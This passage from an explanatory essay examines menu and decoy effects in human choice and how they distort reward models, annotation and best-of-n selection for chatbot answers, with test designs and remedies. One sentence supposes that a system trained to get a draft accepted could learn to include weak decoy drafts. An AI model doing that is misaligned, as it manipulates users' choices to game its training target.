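| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs, 3.0 average | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs, 4.9 average | $31,200 | $32,700 |
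| Player with 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $228 | $212 |
| Player with 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $204 | $256 |

Students who saw both programmers offered $2,000 more to the experienced one, though that gap could be chance (p = 0.1). Among students who saw only one programmer, offers were $5,900 higher for the one with better grades. The reversal as a whole was highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but not whether 10 programs was a lot. Students who saw both candidates could tell that one had written seven times as many. Hsee tested this explanation by telling students that most CD players had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. They could then judge a single player's sound, and the reversal disappeared. They offered more for the player with less distortion whether they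 saw it alone ($222 against $177) or beside the other ($222 against $186).

People may even value the worse of two options more when they see each one alone. In the review, one set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and another had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one, but people who saw only one set offered more for the smaller one. In the same way, a long answer with a few clumsy sentences could be rated below a tidy short one, even if it contains everything in the short answer and more.

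The closest case to chatbot answers is a set of experiments in which students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who said little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Hsee and colleagues cite the psychologist Herbert Marsh, who suggested that students can judge a speaker's expressiveness alone but need a comparison to judge how much a lecture covers. If that is right, a user who sees one answer will notice its tone and layout more than its omissions. But comparison doesn't always draw attention to substance. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, AI judges made more mistakes on deceptive pairs when they compared the answers directly.

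These studies don't show how often preferences between chatbot answers would reverse, because the researchers chose options that traded an easily judged quality against one that is hard to judge. Most situations fall between the two extremes. A regular user may compare an answer with others they remember, and an expert may not need a comparison to notice a mistake. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the reversal, so results from pairs may not extend to sixteen answers.

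### Is menu dependence a mistake?

A choice that depends on the menu need not be a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's goals, values or social norms. Suppose one apple is left in a basket at dinner. A polite guest takes nothing, but would take an apple if there were two. Adding a second apple can therefore raise the chance that the guest takes the first, which violates regularity even though the guest has made no mistake.

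Sen's 1997 paper describes a guest at a garden party who would like the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it. If the host leads the guest to that chair, the guest is happy to sit in it. The guest's willingness to take the chair depends on who chooses it, which matters for best-of-n sampling because its users receive an answer without choosing it.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show that such behaviour is compatible with a fixed preference. They separate what a person wants from what a norm permits. Let $A_N(S)$ be the options that norm $N$ allows on menu $S$. The person then chooses

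$$C(S)=\{x\in A_N(S): x \text{ is at least as good as every } y\in A_N(S)\}.$$

The guest prefers an apple to nothing on both menus, but the norm rules out the apple when it is the last one.

Menus can also provide information. In one version of a 1957 example by Luce and the game theorist Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses chicken over steak. When the diner learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, they order the steak instead. They don't want frog's legs, but they infer that a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a good steak.

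Sen also gives an example in which an acquaintance invites someone to tea. The person accepts, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing the options from their consequences. Suppose that tea in an ordinary house is worth 10 to the guest, staying at home is worth 5, and tea in a house where people take cocaine is worth 0. If the guest thinks there is a 10% chance of cocaine in the house, the invitation is worth 9 on average. If the host offers cocaine, the invitation is worth 0. The offer changes what the guest believes about the house, not how much the guest values each outcome.

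Critics can reply that these examples leave relevant details out of the descriptions of the options. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so a person who treats them differently hasn't reversed any preference. This reply preserves the theory of consistent choice. But if any difference between menus can make an option count as a new one, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, and choices from one menu can't be used to predict choices from another. The universal logit has the same weakness.

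It is also hard to say which menu shows people's true preference. A pair is a menu too, so we can't assume that the pairwise vote is correct and that a third option distorts it. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. This rule doesn't favour any menu, but it often leaves options unranked, and a best-of-n system still has to return an answer.

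### Does a decoy carry information?

Switching from one option to another because a decoy was added seems like a plain mistake. A shopper who knows the price and quality of two beers learns nothing more about either from a third that costs more and is no better.

The usual reply is that shoppers may know a product's price and quality without knowing what is normal or good value. Cognitive Wonderland's blog post *Are We Rational?* discusses an experiment with warranties. People thought a moderate price for extra mileage cover was a good deal if they had first seen options where it was expensive, but not if they had first seen options where it was cheap. Both reactions make sense if prices reflect what sellers think the cover is worth.

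A similar argument applies to middle options. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a theory in which shoppers know less about what they need than about how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone who wants an average television but knows nothing about screen sizes might sensibly buy the middle one, if the range in the shop reflects what people buy. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows that a compromise effect can arise when shoppers in a market make rational inferences like this. Firms can exploit those inferences by adding an expensive product of excessively high quality.

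Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people learn from the range of options on offer. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when the set of alternatives was dense. They argue that people take a crowded market as a sign that other buyers care about small differences in quality.

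But information can't explain every decoy effect. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the strength of the effect depended on the order of the options, although every order included the same products and attributes. Decoys have also changed which rectangle people choose as the largest, even though seeing a smaller rectangle gives no information about which of the other two is larger. So at least part of the effect seems to come from how people compare options.

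The argument about good value is also weaker for best-of-n candidates than for products in a shop, because a language model wrote the candidates and no seller chose the range to suit buyers. If 14 of 16 answers are long, that reflects how the model tends to write and is weak evidence of what readers want.

However, the candidates can provide evidence about the facts. If 15 answers give one date and the sixteenth gives another, the sixteenth is more likely to be wrong, unless the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't use this evidence.

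When a selector returns only one answer, a useful test is whether the reason for preferring it would still hold if the user never saw the others. A wrong date is still wrong when seen alone, so the selector should compare the candidates to detect it. But if a long answer seems concise only next to a padded one, the selector should ignore that advantage because the user won't see the padded answer.

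### A single returned answer

In this setting, the choice people would make from all the candidates matters only as evidence of each candidate's quality. In the earlier example, the short answer beats the long one 55:45 but loses to it when a padded answer is added. If the padded answer contains no useful information, its presence is no reason to return the long answer. A pairwise reward model is then right to ignore the padded answer's presence, and the user isn't harmed when the model fails to predict the three-way vote as a result.

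The same reward model can still mispredict the user's experience, because annotators saw two answers and the user sees one. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with loudspeakers. A buyer comparing two pairs in a shop can hear that the ugly pair sounds slightly better than the handsome one. At home, the buyer no longer notices the difference in sound but still has to look at the speakers. Similarly, annotators may reward a small difference in phrasing that no user would notice, and give too little weight to a pleasant tone.

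Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the answer. Hsee and colleagues suggest that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how much people will enjoy something they experience alone. For a poem, enjoyment may be all that matters. For a question about a medicine, an error matters even if the reader would never notice it, so an annotator who spots it by comparing two answers gives the reward model useful information.

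Developers can collect judgements of single answers. Lambert mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from such votes. But he says that developers don't often use alternatives to pairs extensively. These votes are closer to the user's situation, but they can reward a confident answer whose mistakes nobody noticed. A numerical rating isn't necessarily made by looking at one answer alone. In PRISM, for example, people usually rated each answer with three others on the screen.

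Asking annotators to imagine seeing an answer on its own may not solve the problem. *General Evaluability Theory*, which extends Hsee's earlier work, also covers cases where people mispredict how much a difference will matter to themselves or others.

### Several drafts side by side

If the system shows several drafts and lets the user pick one, the user's choice from that menu is a sensible target. A pairwise reward model predicts the right kind of choice when there are two drafts, if its annotators resemble the users. With three or more, it can't account for vote-splitting between near-copies or for decoy effects.

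Choosing which drafts to show is a different problem from finding the best one. In the table of ratings above, the medium and short answers have the highest pairwise win rates. If users see those two, they rate their favourite 6.6 on average. If they see the short and long answers instead, the average is 8.1, because nearly everyone gets the style they prefer. A reward model that scores each draft separately doesn't account for this benefit of offering different styles, and a system that showed its two top-scoring drafts would lose the benefit if they were near-copies.

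A high acceptance rate isn't a reliable sign of success. If a weak draft makes another look good, a system trained only to get a particular draft accepted could learn to include weak ones, as some firms do with products. The person who picks the draft may also not be the person who reads it. A customer service worker who picks one of several suggested replies evaluates them jointly, but the customer will evaluate the chosen reply separately.

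### Labels collected from menus

When annotators choose from several answers, some influences on their choice are worth keeping. For instance, a correct date in a third answer may help an annotator reject an answer with the wrong date. A pairwise reward model trained on these choices can learn from that correction, even though its input doesn't include the third answer.

But the same training can make a reward model always favor an answer that people prefer only when a particular alternative is present. In the example above, people favor the short answer over the long one 55:45, but favor the long one 57:43 when the padded answer is present. If half the menus include the padded answer and developers split the choices into pairs, the long answer wins about 51% of the combined comparisons. The reward model then gives the long answer the higher score, and a best-of-n system returns it to users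 who will never see the padded one. More labels from the same mix of menus would only reinforce this order.

Annotators may also favour an answer because it is easy to defend against the others on the screen. Simonson's decoys had a stronger effect on students who expected others to evaluate their choices, and annotators often know that someone will check their work. A user who receives one answer has no choice to defend, so a reward model that learns to favour defensible answers is predicting annotators' behaviour rather than users' satisfaction.

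## How can a menu effect be tested for and reduced?

Researchers can test for a menu effect by randomly assigning people to see two answers either alone or with a third, then comparing how each group chooses between the original two. Reducing the effect is harder because existing remedies mostly address near-copies and differences in taste. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them reduces the effect of a decoy among chatbot answers.

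### Choosing the answers

The best pairs to start with are those that split people almost evenly, because a small shift can change the winner and decoys work best on people who are close to undecided. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* takes this approach with the decision model Jev, using one round of calls to find close contests and fresh calls to measure the shifts. If the same calls had been used for both, some pairs that looked tied only by luck would have seemed to shift when a third option was added.

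Finding ties takes many votes. Community Alignment has at least ten judgements of the same menu for some prompts, but a 5–5 split among ten people is consistent with a true share from 19% to 81%. With 100 votes, an even split narrows the range to 40–60%. An even split can also come from two groups with firm opinions, and a decoy would change few of their minds. Asking some people about the same pair twice would show whether individuals change their answers.

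Call the long answer about Oppenheimer A and the short one B. Each kind of third answer tests something different:

| Third answer | Example | If values are fixed | If the menu changes values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | A padded version of A with a wrong date | Neither A's share nor B's can rise | A's share may rise, or B's if the mistake counts against A |
| Extreme | A much longer answer that puts A in the middle | It probably takes more from A than from B | A may gain on B |
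| Near-copy | A in different words | It takes share mainly from A | The result is hard to tell apart from fixed values |
| Unrelated | An answer in a different style | It takes share from both | The odds may shift because there is more to read |

A separate group should check the decoy first. Nearly everyone should prefer A to the padded version, but fewer should prefer B to it. Without this check, researchers could blame a failed test on a badly made decoy.

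The extreme answer may take enough share from A to hide a compromise effect. To avoid this, researchers could show the extreme answer without letting people choose it, as Simonson did with batteries. If each answer has a fixed value, showing the extreme one should then have no effect on the split between A and B. But annotators might skip an answer they can't choose, or wonder what is wrong with it.

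### Why the test needs a placebo

Any third answer gives people more to read and may make them choose less carefully. Jev's odds changed even when the added option was an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability. To separate the effect of adding any third answer from a decoy effect, another group should see A and B with a placebo, a third answer that is about as popular as the decoy but doesn't particularly resemble A or B.

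The placebo's popularity matters because careless choices can look like a menu effect. Suppose A is four times as strong as B, and people follow Luce's rule 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. The odds of choosing A over B are 3.5 to 1 with a very weak third answer (a fortieth of A's strength) and 3.2 to 1 with one slightly stronger than A. This 0.10 difference in log-odds is as large as the average shift that Bakshi and colleagues found with AI judges, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If A and B are equally strong, random choices leave the odds at 1 to 1, which is another reason to start with close pairs.

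Bakshi and colleagues used two placebos, one drawn at random and one matched in strength to the near-copy it replaced. Both gave an average shift of 0.10, so unequal strength doesn't explain their result. A test with several kinds of third answer needs a placebo for each kind. The placebo for a decoy could be an answer that is plainly worse than both A and B, and the placebo for a near-copy could be an equally good answer in another style.

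### Positions, prompts and people

Researchers should use every possible order of the answers equally often, which means two orders for two answers and six for three. Rotating three answers through only the orders ABD, BDA and DAB puts each answer in every position, but A still comes before B in two of the three orders.

The analysis should compare choices within each prompt, because pooling prompts can create a shift when IIA holds for every one of them. Bakshi and colleagues used the Mantel–Haenszel method, which combines the odds ratios from separate prompts:

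$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/N_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/N_k}.$$

For prompt $k$, $a_k$ people choose A and $b_k$ choose B when the decoy is present, $c_k$ choose A and $d_k$ choose B with the placebo, and $N_k$ is the total. A ratio of 1 means the decoy has no more effect than the placebo.

Opposite effects can still cancel. A decoy might help A on some prompts and make readers distrust A on others. The Jev test handled this by squaring the shift for each text. If $\Delta$ is the shift, and $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the differences between two identical runs with two and three options, the statistic is

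$$y=\Delta^2-\frac{n_2^2+n_3^2}{2}.$$

Random variation makes $\Delta^2$ too large. The second term estimates this excess, so the average of $y$ is the average squared shift without the noise. To estimate the noise with people, researchers would need two separate groups for each menu.

Even within a single prompt, a change in the odds may come from pooling people with different tastes. To test whether individuals choose differently when the menu changes, the same people must choose from both menus, half of them seeing the pair first. The two sessions should be well apart, though many of the students Huber and colleagues tested seem to have repeated their earlier choices even after two weeks. Some people should see the same menu both times, to show how often they switch when the options stay the same.

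### How many choices are enough?

For two groups of equal size, the number of usable choices needed in each is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are A's shares of the choices between A and B in the two conditions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

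| A's share moves from 50% to | Shift in log-odds | Usable choices per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 6,260 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1,560 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 380 |

Only choices of A or B are usable. If the third answer is a near-copy and takes a quarter of the choices, each condition needs about 2,080 choices to leave 1,560 usable ones. Testing four kinds of third answer, with a correction for the number of tests, raises the number of usable choices needed to about 2,220 per condition.

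These figures assume that choices are independent, which is optimistic if the choices come from only a few prompts. Suppose a decoy moves A's share by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts. With 1,560 choices per condition, the chance of detecting the average effect is about 42% with 20 prompts, 69% with 100 and 77% with 390. Adding prompts is therefore better than collecting more choices on the same ones.

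Two changes to the design can reduce the number of choices needed. The first is to give one group a decoy that favours A and the other group a decoy that favours B. If each decoy moves an even split by 5 points, A gets 55% in one group and 45% in the other, and about 390 usable choices per group are enough. The second is to have the same people choose from both menus. If 12.5% of them switch towards A when the decoy is present and 7.5% switch towards B, about 625 people choosing twice would be enough, instead of 3,120 people choosing once.

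### The limits of testing IIA

Luce estimated in 1959 that comparing the odds on a menu of two with the odds on a menu of three would take thousands of choices. Testing whether IIA holds on every menu is much harder, because sixteen answers form 65,519 menus of two or more, and IIA could fail on any of them.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that if every possible menu is tested, detecting every IIA violation of a given size takes a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options, $n$. The minimum number of choices grows roughly with the square root of $d$, the sum of the sizes of all the menus tested, and $d$ is about $n2^{n-1}$ for every menu that can be formed from $n$ options. If only pairs are tested, the minimum grows in proportion to $n$. A developer needs to test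 only the kinds of menus that annotators and users see, but finding no effect with one type of decoy wouldn't show that IIA holds for the others.

The proof also helps identify datasets that can't test IIA. A dataset can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every answer and every menu, and a line from each menu to each answer on it. If the lines form no closed loop, Luce's rule can fit any pattern of choices. Preference data in which each answer appears on only one menu have no loops, however many people vote. Showing A and B alone and again with a third answer creates a loop.

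Economists also have standard tests that estimate scores with and without one of the options. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which these tests often rejected IIA when it held and often missed real violations, even with very large samples. A direct comparison between randomly assigned groups is easier to trust.

### What each remedy can fix

If a test finds an effect, the right remedy depends on the cause:

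| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing near-copies | Vote-splitting | Effects of answers that are not near-copies | A reliable measure of similarity |
| Three-way choices | Unknown correlations between tastes | Values that change with the menu | More reading for annotators |
| Several reward models | Disagreement between people | Uncertainty about which preferences occur together, and menu effects | Training and running several models |
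| A new question or annotator training | Annotators choosing by a different rule from the one the model assumes | Differences in taste | Little for a question, more for training |
| Less weight on suspect choices | Biases that an AI judge can recognize | Biases that look like ordinary preferences | An AI judgement of every comparison |

None of these directly addresses best-of-n sampling's tendency to pick answers that a reward model overrates. Scoring each candidate with a separate yes-or-no question can remove menu effects from an AI judge, but it made Jev less accurate.

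### Removing near-copies

The Jev researchers advise users to remove near-duplicates from the list. Doing this before labelling or list-wise judging prevents vote-splitting, but it makes no difference to a reward model that scores each answer separately. It could also remove some decoys, since a padded answer is often a flawed near-copy of another.

Removing near-copies from a menu can discard a correct answer and keep a wrong one. Software that measures similarity may rate two answers as almost identical when they differ only in a date, even though one of them is wrong. Reward models need to learn such distinctions, so developers could still show near-copies to annotators in pairs, where no third answer can gain or lose votes.

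Developers can also keep near-copies in the training data and use the weighting method mentioned earlier. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) represents each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For example, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two answers to 0.34 and 0.24. Without weighting, the two copies would make up half of the answers.

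Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an answer has little effect on the scores learned under weighted training, a guarantee that ordinary training lacks. In their experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under ordinary training, but hardly affected the scores under weighted training. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

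The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, which isn't true of the two answers with different dates. Weighting also doesn't fully remove the influence of other answers. In the example with red, blue and green, it would stop extra copies of green from adding to red's advantage, but red would still beat blue if all three colours had equal weight.

### Three-way choices and groups of annotators

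Some three-way choices would help developers learn which tastes occur together, since Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that these choices contain information that pairs lack. A developer collecting 100,000 comparisons could show a third answer in only about 3,200 of them, half with a decoy and half with a placebo. This is enough to detect a 5-point shift if the answers are close and the prompts varied. The correlated probit could learn correlations from such data, but not a decoy effect.

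Another approach is to train several reward models to represent different groups of people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) without knowing who cast each vote. If 30% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 30% of the total weight should prefer it too. The researchers add models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. They prove that the number of models needed is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable average squared error. Their trained sets matched the votes better than could any single reward model that always prefers the same answer in a given pair.

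Matching pairwise votes doesn't guarantee correct predictions for a larger menu. In the earlier example of two groups with identical pairwise votes, a set of reward models trained on Group 1's votes could match them perfectly while representing Group 2's preferences. A mixture of fixed rankings also can't produce an attraction effect. A system that returns a single answer still needs a rule for whose preferences to follow.

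### Changing the question or training annotators

Changing what annotators do is easy to try. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The researchers wanted some people to favour the route that had earned more points so far, and others to favour the one with better decisions, even if the points came later.

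People followed the points rule more closely when asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05), but the effect was small and there were only nine people per condition. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly encouraged a different one.

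Training had clearer effects, making people follow either rule more closely (p < 0.01, ten people per condition). When others learned a rule in one game and then played a different game, only the points rule carried over significantly. People who had learned the decision rule reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect these people were tired.

But labels that fit a rule better don't always produce a better reward model. After people learned the points rule, reward models trained on their choices led to good play less often than those trained on ordinary choices. The researchers could check this because they had set the value of everything in the game. Developers have no such list of values for chatbot answers, so they might make annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model without learning any more about what users want.

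To try to reduce menu effects, researchers could ask annotators a question such as "Which answer would you rather receive on its own?" The experiments with routes used only pairs, so they don't show whether this question would weaken a decoy's effect. Researchers could check by running the test described above with half the annotators answering the usual question and half answering the new one.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

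Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep all the labels but reduce the influence of those that an AI judge thinks are biased. They multiply the difference between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry model by

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big),$$

where $D$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that bias affected the choice, $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply the influence falls. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$ (values invented here), $\beta$ is 0.98 when $D$ is 0.1 and 0.02 when $D$ is 0.9. If the two answers start with equal scores, the first choice has about 55 times as much influence on training as the second.

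The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger common biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with this method gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% when $\beta$ was the same for every label. The 1.7% figure is a weak comparison because a constant $\beta$ does little more than rescale the scores, so the model still learns to prefer the biased answer.

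The method depends on how well the judge detects each type of bias. For the 21 types that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a constant $\beta$. For the four types that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also needed questions with known answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic mistakes.

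Such a judge would have difficulty recognizing a decoy effect from a single choice. In the earlier example, about a fifth of the people who chose the long answer did so because of the padded one, but their choices look the same as everyone else's. Giving less weight to every choice of the long answer would mostly discount genuine preferences. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrules what people say they prefer, and the risk is greater here because a third answer can also give people a good reason to change their minds.

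A developer who has measured the decoy's effect in a randomized test could correct for it directly. If a padded copy adds 0.5 to the long answer's log-odds, the developer can include that 0.5 in the training model whenever annotators saw the copy, and leave it out when scoring answers for users. This is similar to the correction for related models in Chatbot Arena and has the same weakness, which is that an effect measured on one set of prompts and answers may not apply to new ones.
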